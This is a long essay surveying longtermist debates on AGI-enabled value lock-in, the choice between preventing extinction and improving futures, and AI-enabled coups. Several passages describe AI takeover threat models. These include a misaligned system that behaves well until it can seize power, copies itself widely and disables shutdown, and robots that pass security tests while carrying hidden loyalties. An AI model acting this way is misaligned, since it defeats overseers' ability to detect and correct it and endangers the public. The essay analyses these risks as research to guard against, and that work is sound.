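# What AGI-enabled lock-in implies for longtermist and AI safety priorities

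## What is lock-in, and why would AGI make it possible?

Lock-in is an event that settles some important feature of civilisation for a very long time. The idea matters most to longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Much of their work concerns extinction risk and the wider category of existential risk, which also includes any other drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. Lock-in was part of that wider category early on. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts these futures into a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed for good, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can undo.

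In October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make extreme kinds of lock-in technically feasible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Nearly all later writing on the subject starts from this paper. Finnveden wrote most of the text, building partly on an unfinished report by Riedel. Forethought hosts the full document under a later date, as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

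### Two ways to define it

Finnveden and colleagues (2022) define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather, or the DNA of people not yet born, as random. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so does a scattering of independent space colonies after which no one can coordinate the whole again. They worry most about value lock-in, in which powerful actors could have come to hold many different values, but after some point all hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Value lock-in need not be permanent; millions of years are enough if it also makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

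Ord instead says that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Suppose a government builds AI police who dislike constitutional amendments. The police could let an amendment through at any time, but they never will. Whether the constitution is "impossible" to change depends on whether the police count among those who could change it. Finnveden and colleagues dropped the wording because such questions are so hard to answer. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In some of the central cases the term should cover, he argues, the people in power could alter society, "it's just that they won't".

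As its authors acknowledge, the 2022 definition also does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments, because the uncertainty is gone in both cases. MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from lesser effects, since "notable" and "significantly reduced" are matters of degree. He therefore prefers a broader term, persistent path-dependence, for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for much of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change its value.

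### The argument, step by step

In MacAskill's example of how lock-in could work, one country, company or coalition dominates the world after AGI and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. It then puts that AGI in control of the police and the army, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working AGIs, which learn on the job, still have its goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

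Storing values is the easy part of lock-in. Writing preserved the words of the people who wrote the Bible, but nobody can ask them about a moral problem they never imagined. A stored mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had spent years discussing edge cases with the founders, could answer such questions. Digital error correction would keep the file intact by storing several copies of each bit, comparing them regularly, and resetting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has probability p of flipping on any day and N copies are compared daily, the data are corrupted only when a majority flip on the same day. The probability of this is roughly p raised to the power (N+1)/2, times the number of ways to choose that majority.

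In reply to a sceptical reader, Finnveden estimated how reliably digital data could be preserved for a billion years, using the failure rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. A single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting that long. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte would still collect about a million errors. With five, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving. Keeping five copies at each of five sites around the world, to guard against earthquakes and technicians' mistakes, would take 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden if applied to all of a civilisation's data, but trivial for the minds of a few decision-makers. The estimate assumes a working civilisation that replaces hardware as it fails.

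Even a perfectly preserved constitution needs someone to carry it out. Past regimes relied on people, who age, die, hold their own opinions and sometimes betray their rulers. AGI systems could do all their jobs, from commanding the army to generating power. These systems would not age, and destroying one would be pointless because it could be restored from a backup. They also would not defect if they were aligned, meaning that they pursued the goals intended by their principal (the person or group they serve).

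No one yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems will be aligned, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so no one would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban unaligned rivals, which would let it use AI that is slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected. Its founders may also accept AI that only roughly shares their values, since the alternative is to trust future generations. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

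Value drift is harder to prevent than accidental data corruption. Error correction can't stop a mind from reading new facts, processing them correctly and coming to want something else. The 2022 paper proposes institutional remedies. The institution resets its AI workers to a tested state as often as their jobs allow, and has copies that have seen less supervise those that have seen more. For a momentous decision, it runs several fresh copies of the original, presents the evidence to each in a different order, and checks whether they agree. If an argument reliably makes them disagree, a cautious institution can refuse to consider it again. In the extreme, it can stop all philosophy or all technological change. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go so far. They also point out that treating AIs this way could seriously wrong them, if AIs can be wronged.

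The remaining threats to a locked-in institution are accidents and enemies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten whole civilisations mainly by darkening the sky, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could keep running until the sky cleared. Loyal AIs could outnumber everyone else, including rebels. A rich AI economy could afford one AI watcher per person, though the institution probably wouldn't need that many. It might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, on Earth or in space. The authors are most uncertain about hacking, since one flaw could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

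### How sure they are, and of what

They regard the points about storage and disruption as solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. If nothing new happens, there is little to learn or drift towards.

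A society that lasts billions or trillions of years faces further problems. It has to develop the technology to leave Earth before the Sun destroys the planet, and it may meet aliens as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

All of this concerns what a determined group could do. The paper barely addresses whether anyone will do it, and perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change. Nor does the paper treat stability as bad in itself. People might want to fix basic human rights permanently, and some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever locking in. According to the paper, a plausibly good arrangement would resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection.

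### MacAskill's additions

MacAskill goes further, arguing that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to have lasting effects of this kind. Several of the proposed routes don't require a constitution or AI police.

One way AGI could enable lock-in is by making rulers immortal. MacAskill writes that if Stalin could have uploaded and copied his mind in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been Stalin. But the evidence that tyrannies end because tyrants die is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would keep power for only four more years if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both may be right, since most dictators lose power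 long before they would die of old age. In that case, a longer life would mainly help rulers who had already protected themselves against coups, so filling the army with copies of Stalin would do more to preserve his rule than making him immortal.

Lock-in could also come from the way people design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose their values. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were designed to be loyal. Lock-in could also happen in a free society if each generation gave the next its own moral opinions, because that would remove one of the ways those opinions have improved. People could also lock in their own views by modifying themselves. A zealot, for example, could choose to become unshakeably certain and to want to stay that way.

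Space settlement could also lead to lock-in, even if no one intends it. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them. Allocating them first come, first served would favour whoever was powerful at the time of settlement, and auctioning them would favour whoever was rich. Agreements could hold even without a world government. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely.

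MacAskill's most original point may be that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A world government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the following 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, purely for illustration, that each period is twice as long as the last and the regime has a 5% chance of falling in each one. After 20 periods, or more than ten million years, it would have a 36% chance of still being in power. But keeping the risk per period constant means halving the risk per year each time, and no government has ever managed that for long. The claim therefore depends on the mechanisms already described.

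### Doubts

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, made "highly stable civilizations" lasting billions of years part of the case in the *Most Important Century* series. In the 2021 post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and called the earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Karnofsky argued that technology could plausibly remove ageing, generational turnover, natural shocks and the difficulty of keeping track of a country. But competition between societies could continue, because digital governments can attack each other too. It might end if one power gets far enough ahead, if the great powers divide up the galaxy by treaty, or if space favours the defender. Karnofsky was far from confident that any of these would happen, and thought most of the series would still hold without lock-in.

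The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that immortality gives a mind neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, and software never dies but still rots. Hanson also doubts that any one AI project will suddenly outrun everyone else, and he expects rival aliens in about a billion years anyway. The point about aliens does little to weaken the thesis, since a billion years easily satisfies the 2022 definition. The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because a firm cannot restore its founders' minds and have them check on its current leaders. Software is a better example, because it often rots when the world changes and it stays the same. An institution with fixed values can avoid that problem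 only by slowing change in the world around it.

There is now some direct evidence on drift, though from systems far simpler than the ones in the argument. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put AI agents in a simulated stock market and told them to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models held to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started with a record of weaker agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct course. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) traces drift in coding agents to three likely factors: how well the instruction fits the model's own values, adversarial pressure, and accumulated context. These results partly support the 2022 remedies, because a reset wipes accumulated context. But the supervisors in that scheme have to read what the agents they supervise have been doing, and could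 pick up drift from it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised the most serious objection. Imagine a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design of pleasure-producing matter, twice as efficient as the old. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they all accept it and start making something else. Majority voting would not help, because it corrects errors only when they are independent. Finnveden replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions, or forbid nearly all its AIs to do anything resembling philosophy, but added that the second option seemed like a bad idea. Dai was not satisfied, because new technology often raises philosophical questions that someone has to answer. Dai also thinks that how much value lock-in would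 sacrifice matters more than whether it is feasible, because a method that loses 99% of the universe's potential value is very different from one that loses little.

The thesis could also fail because values converge. If some form of moral realism is true, or if people who think for long enough end up agreeing, then institutions that keep thinking will end up with much the same values wherever they began. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim that many different value systems could be stabilised would then hold only for institutions that refused to think certain things through. Competition could also produce a less appealing convergence, in which the hardest-working and most aggressive minds take over the galaxy. Hanson takes that possibility seriously, but guesses that values would converge much faster under central powers strong enough to regulate the competition.

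## Is it better to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive?

Many longtermists have put survival first. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians who add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

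A second claim, often made alongside the first, is that the effects of almost anything we do now will fade over millions of years, because laws lapse, empires fall and moral fashions change. Extinction is the exception because it is permanent. On this view, we should focus on preventing extinction because we can affect whether there is a future but not how good it is.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that the enormous size of the future shows that long-run effects matter, but not that preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to have them. He used "trajectory change" to mean a lasting shift in the broad path of the world's development, including its wealth, technology, culture and happiness. One of his examples was the US Constitution, which could easily have been different and is now hard to change. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory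 change, but *Past and future trajectory changes*, a later post, limits the term to improvements that don't come from preventing one.

### Extinction risk is not existential risk

Trajectory change can be compared with reducing extinction risk or with reducing existential risk, and people often confuse the two comparisons. Permanent global totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. Preventing it would improve the futures in which we survive, and would also follow Maxipok. Maxipok leaves out smaller changes, such as a somewhat fairer division of space or somewhat better laws for digital minds.

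The confusion arose in March 2025 during *Existential Choices Debate Week* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Participants voted on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" to cover all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. If a misaligned AI killed every human and then built a civilisation, that would not count as extinction, so most AI safety work counted as improving futures.

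The comments in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) show that voters handled this differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against prioritising extinction while holding that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly the other way. The reasons people gave are more useful than a tally of such votes, which would not tell us much.

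### Does everything else wash out?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill answers the wash-out claim by arguing that AGI could remove most of what made the past so changeable, such as the deaths of rulers and invasions by neighbours. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball is unpredictable until it settles in a slot.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so he expects this century to settle a substantial part of how good the future will be. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that anyone knows which changes would make the future better or can bring them about.

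The reply also depends on how likely lock-in is. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought improvements to values and institutions were far more likely to wash out than extinction is, unless some lock-in event fixes them. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

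Part of that disagreement may be about definitions. MacAskill put the chance that this century we pass a point of no return towards the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth at perhaps 1–5%. His co-author Fin Moorhouse put the chance of such an extinction this century well below 1%, since even an AI catastrophe would probably leave AI survivors. If those figures are right, lock-in doesn't have to be very likely to compete with extinction as a priority. Mogensen also pointed out that the longtermist case for survival arguably needs a stability assumption of its own. Getting through this century matters enormously only if later centuries are much safer, since otherwise it just delays extinction.

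Anyone who accepts the wash-out claim also has trouble explaining why AI takeover should be a priority. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Calling this bad for the long run requires predicting that an AI-run civilisation would be worse than a human-run one, which is a prediction about the quality of a future with civilisation in it. MacAskill sees no strong reason why we could justify that prediction but not one about whether American or Chinese hegemony would turn out better. Someone could object that human-run futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-run ones, but MacAskill answers that human-run futures also differ dramatically in value.

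The sceptic's one available reply is that AI successors probably would not matter morally, as Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, told the symposium. If so, a takeover that killed everyone else would leave the universe as empty of value as extinction would. That position is consistent, but it relies on a contested view about AI minds, and it gives no reason to fear takeover by AIs that do matter.

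### Putting numbers on the stakes

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as survival multiplied by flourishing. Survival is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. To illustrate, he uses 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best we could feasibly achieve.

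Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making flourishing perfect would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as making survival certain. The first three rows below use MacAskill's inputs, and the last assumes flourishing is already high.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
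|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Nearly everything depends on the second column. If surviving civilisations usually do almost as well as they could, Bostrom's priority is right.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, Forethought, 2026) uses another example to show that Maxipok can do harm. In it, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok recommends creating the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

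They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, counting catastrophe as zero. Write x for the action and b for doing nothing in particular. Then the gain from the action is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. If we set K_b at 100 and ignore other risks, the world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from safety and loses 1 × 5 = 5 from the worse future, for a net loss of 4. To break even, it would have to remove a 5% extinction risk. The example is invented, but the trade-off is realistic enough, since surveillance and central control are obvious responses to cheap weapons of mass destruction.

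The value of preventing human extinction also depends on what would replace us. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the probability that our region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing human extinction is then worth a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace us.

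Both inputs are guesses. Mogensen doubts the first, because the kind of culture that accumulates technology may be a rare accident of evolution. If no other technological species could evolve on Earth, the discount would fall from 75% to 50%. It would also fall, to 37.5% with the original inputs, if our replacements would be half as good as us on average.

### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

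When Beckstead first raised trajectory changes, Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this division Dichotomy. In their precise version, nearly all the probability is in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and nothing we do can move a future outside them. Given some modest further assumptions, the only thing worth doing is shifting probability from the low cluster to the high one.

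Bostrom expected this because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track". Perhaps a decent society is drawn towards the best one, as a planet captures any object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A better version of the argument comes from economics. Suppose people's selfish wants are soon satisfied, while the value they see in doing good grows in proportion to what they spend on it. Then very rich people who are even weakly altruistic will spend nearly everything on doing good. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as wanting to collect galaxies, and people might think that doing good means building endless temples to a favourite god. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the paper's summary on the EA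 Forum, thought these objections too hasty, because people who want to do whatever is actually right, rather than serve a particular cause, should converge in their moral views as they share information. That supports Dichotomy only if such people end up in charge and what they agree on is close to the best.

Value might also have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it. If there were a hundred billion very happy people in a world where war had ended and nature had been restored, few of us would risk a 99.9% chance of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. This suggests that such a world already has much of the value possible. In the symposium, MacAskill called such gambles the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism and said he had no alternative he was excited about.

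MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless argue that the ceiling would have to be in just the right place, low enough for most futures to reach it but high enough that we haven't reached it already. A more serious problem is that badness seems to have no limit, even if goodness does, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10²² star systems in reach, the worst possible future could then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a minuscule chance of it would make survival bad in expectation, and Maxipok would be the wrong rule. A commenter doubted that such hells are likely, because people could end lives not worth living, but this assumes that their rulers would let them.

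The third argument is that the best use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may be thousands of times better than almost anything else a civilisation is likely to do with them. If so, any future not devoted to valorium would have almost no value by comparison. The evidence is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that experiences vary enormously in intensity. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them, and there are signs that pleasure does too.

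Their best reply works even if valorium is real. Different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If those who make valorium hold 30% of it, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and raising their share to 31% improves the future without preventing a catastrophe. They add that we should be unsure about all these theories, and that a mixture of two-cluster and smoother distributions gives plenty of probability to futures of intermediate value.

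A commenter argued instead that if space is split among a vast number of groups, their successes and failures average out. Every surviving future would then have much the same value, and we could influence only whether we survive. This works if the groups' values vary independently, but early decisions could still change the average if the groups inherit their values from a few founders or if the rule for dividing space favours one sort of group.

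Another commenter objected that Maxipok is a heuristic and so cannot be false. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb. The commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. If that is true, Maxipok would usually be a good guide. The world government example shows that the rule can fail, but nobody has shown how often it does, or that people trying to follow a subtler rule would choose better.

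### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his position. This is why he places flourishing only "in the same ballpark" as survival despite the factor of 36. On his numbers, working on survival does more good if the same effort would close a share of the survival gap more than 36 times as large as the share it would close of the flourishing gap.

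Several critics think the difference could be that large. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that we know the main existential threats and at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. By contrast, he argues, the futures that follow survival are open-ended, and an action that helps in one may do harm in another. Another participant, Nick Laing, asked for an example of work from 20 years ago aimed specifically at the future that still matters. He listed successes such as the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage, but these came from people demanding concrete changes in their own time.

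The AI researcher Tyler John replied that AI changes the situation, because if people can build powerful agents with stable, well-understood goals, they can predict what those agents will do with the future. Manheim answered that this is just AI alignment, which most people already count as work on existential risk. He has a point, since the older priorities already recommend the clearest way to influence the far future. But alignment leaves open which goals the agents should have, which is a question about flourishing.

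MacAskill's other reply is that work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, when he himself was sceptical about AI, but research and new organisations then made both fields tractable. The precedent is encouraging, but we are more likely to remember the neglected causes that worked out than the ones that didn't. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the Debate Week, was optimistic about the very best work on improving the future but expected most of what people would actually do to be "confused/doomed".

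A deeper worry is cluelessness, meaning that we may be unable to tell whether an action makes the far future better or worse. "I genuinely have no idea", wrote David Mathers in the Discussion Thread, and Anthony DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for an impartial altruist. But cluelessness does not favour extinction work either. Preventing extinction is good for the long run only if the future is good on balance, and several voters doubted that it would be, citing factory farming and the possibility that people will treat digital minds the same way. If the future could be good or bad, improving it looks safer than making it more likely. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledges that the essay series leaves out negative futures, but says this was to keep the argument focused, not because he thinks they can be ignored.

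### Who decides what counts as better?

Tremlett leaned towards survival for a different reason. He thought that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, and that today's may look just as bad later. He added that most moral views favour preventing extinction, and that he had seen no other plan for shaping the future with such wide support. John was sympathetic to trajectory changes but gave a "cynical and oversimplified" description of them as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Ozzie Gooen worried that if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe, everyone else gets 5% less.

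MacAskill tries to avoid this by aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. This is less partisan than aiming for a particular utopia, but people would still have to agree on what counts as good guidance, and a religious conservative and a utilitarian might not.

Preventing extinction also has many more potential allies. Oscar D noted in the symposium that allies make the work easier but leave less for a longtermist to add. MacAskill agreed and thought the second effect stronger. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. By contrast, almost nobody is willing to pay for good use of other star systems. Chris Clay and Tremlett objected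 that governments use the $10 million figure to choose between small safety measures, and that multiplying it up to extinction is poor evidence of what anyone would spend. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, another forum post, estimates that around ten people work specifically on near-best futures.

Politically, though, how widely a goal is shared may matter more than its calculated value. As a commenter on *Against Maxipok* observed, the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making process, to lock in.

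## Is aligning AI enough, if it serves only a few people?

Aligned AI does what its principal intends, even if the principal is a dictator. In MacAskill's example of lock-in, the AGI that commands the police and the army is faithful to its constitution, and the plan would work just as well with a terrible constitution as with a good one. A bad lock-in could therefore happen if misaligned AI took control from humans, or if aligned AI helped a ruler, a company or a small group take control from everyone else.

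### How each could happen

AI takeover starts with a failure of training and can happen even if nobody wants it. Developers correct a model by penalising bad behaviour, which works only while they can recognise it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a misaligned system smarter than its supervisors might behave well until it could take power safely. By the time anyone noticed, it could have copied itself widely and disabled the means of shutting it down.

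Until now, seizing power has required many people willing to help. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to govern. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the need for helpers, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy.

If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, the simplest way for a leader to rule without human cooperation is to replace them with systems loyal only to that leader. No human would then have to agree to fire on a crowd.

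People who run AI projects could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that others will use. The report's example is autonomous military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

A few senior people in a company or a government might also get exclusive use of superhuman AI. They could use it to outdo any opponent at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and build up their power until they were able to stage a coup.

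Secret loyalty makes the two routes harder to distinguish. The robot army is aligned with the people who built it, but the state that bought it can trust it no more than it could trust a misaligned AI. Auditing a model for secret loyalty is much like auditing it for faking good behaviour for its own ends, so some alignment research should help against both.

Many of the safeguards the report proposes restore a role for people whom AI would otherwise make unnecessary. It says AI projects should write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties so that no one has sole access. It says governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, watch the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

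These measures are sensible, but the people best placed to weaken the rules are also among those most likely to plot a coup. *AI-enabled coups*, the report's summary on the EA Forum, lists the likeliest plotters as leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Buying from several suppliers helps only if their systems don't all fail in the same way. Wider sharing also gives more people the chance to misuse what they receive. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have superintelligent advice without the knowledge of how to design bioweapons, but the two are hard to separate if the same system has both.

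### Which would come first?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger from humans to come earlier than the danger from AI acting alone. Such an AI has to acquire money, weapons and authority from nothing, whereas a president or a general already has them. AI that is too weak to overthrow a government by itself might therefore be strong enough to help someone in office do it.

This seems right about which is easier, but the easier one isn't necessarily more likely. Most people who could attempt a coup never do, while misalignment might appear by default in every advanced system. Anyone plotting a coup would also need AI reliable enough to risk their life on.

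Plotters might get that last judgement wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily have humans control it during the coup. So someone who cares only about AI takeover still has a reason to prevent human coups. The commenter added that if the AI did hand power back, that would at least suggest that alignment was working.

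### Which would be worse?

There are reasons to think a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI. Nearly everyone values something that others would recognise as good, such as friendship, beauty or the happiness of their own children. A dictator after an intelligence explosion would also be so rich that giving everyone else a comfortable life would cost almost nothing. A human might also reflect, and with centuries to think and honest advisers, some rulers would probably become kinder than when they took over. A misaligned AI might care about nothing that people would recognise as good, and have no reason to start.

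But people who seize power are likely to be more ruthless than average, and some would be sadists. An indifferent AI might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no motive to keep its enemies alive and suffering. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even a small chance of a ruler who wants others to suffer could outweigh a good deal of ordinary human decency. It's also unclear how alien a misaligned AI would be. Developers train current models on human writing and try to make them honest and helpful, so a system that came out slightly wrong might still have better values than a person willing to stage a coup.

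The argument from reflection also has a weakness, because a ruler with total power never has to listen to criticism. The ruler would also choose what kind of AI advisers to have. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such advisers could sycophantically confirm their users' beliefs or push users to question them.

One-person rule would also prevent compromise between moral views. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in twenty has values that would produce a near-best future, and that everyone else's values would produce almost nothing worthwhile. Picking a ruler at random would give a 5% chance of a near-best future. Sharing resources equally would give 5% of that value for certain, so the expected value is the same. Sharing becomes better if people can trade. If most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, and those with the better values care about distant galaxies, each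 group could get nearly everything it wants. A lone ruler has nobody to trade with and need not give any weight to other people's views, even those that turn out to be right.

These arguments don't support a confident ranking. The case for preferring a human ruler is stronger for a fairly ordinary person who ends up with too much power than for the sort of person who would plan to get it. An overall judgment across both kinds of ruler depends on guesses about AI motives that nobody can yet check.

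### Could anyone undo it?

After an AI takeover, humans could regain control only if the AI allowed it. After a human takeover, at least one person could still reverse it, because aligned AI would obey an order to restore elections. Spain offers a partial precedent. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and Juan Carlos helped to turn the country into a democracy. But this happened only after Franco died, and AGI could make rulers immortal or let them design successors who would never depart from their wishes.

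Everyone else would be shut out in either case. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that later, more powerful AI could not simply restore the balance of power, because the usurpers would control it.

One important difference is that a coup captures only a country or a company. A new regime could try to reach lock-in escape velocity, using each period of safety to secure a longer one, but it would have to get ahead of foreign rivals or come to terms with them.

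Outer space is one place where a leader might get ahead. Earth can't support unlimited industry, partly because waste heat would eventually warm the planet too much. Some orbits also offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) ask in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* whether a leader could use an early start there to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else without effective opposition.

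They find that peaceful methods do little to hinder rivals. A first mover that occupied the best orbits and lunar sites could add perhaps $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5–7% of the price of a roughly trillion-dollar space industry. Force could hinder rivals more. A network of orbiting interceptors that destroyed rockets as they launched might cost $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford it and is already pursuing a missile defence system with similar capabilities. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth.

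Stone and colleagues put about 10% on space reflecting the balance of power on Earth, about 85% on a big lead that a well-resourced follower could still close, and about 5% on a decisive advantage. Most of the lead in the 85% case comes from industry growing quickly in space, and shutting rivals out adds only a little to it, so the 85% is not the chance of a lock-out. The first mover could be a democracy, so the 5% is not the risk of dictatorship either. The estimates suggest that other countries would probably keep some chance of resisting a regime that moved into space first, though 5% is a large risk for something as hard to reverse as permanent domination. The estimates also leave out other ways in which space might lead to a decisive advantage.

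### Can it wait for superintelligence?

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment must come first. They argue that if it fails, humanity loses control and no other preparation matters, but if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can help us solve our other problems, including tyranny. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view.

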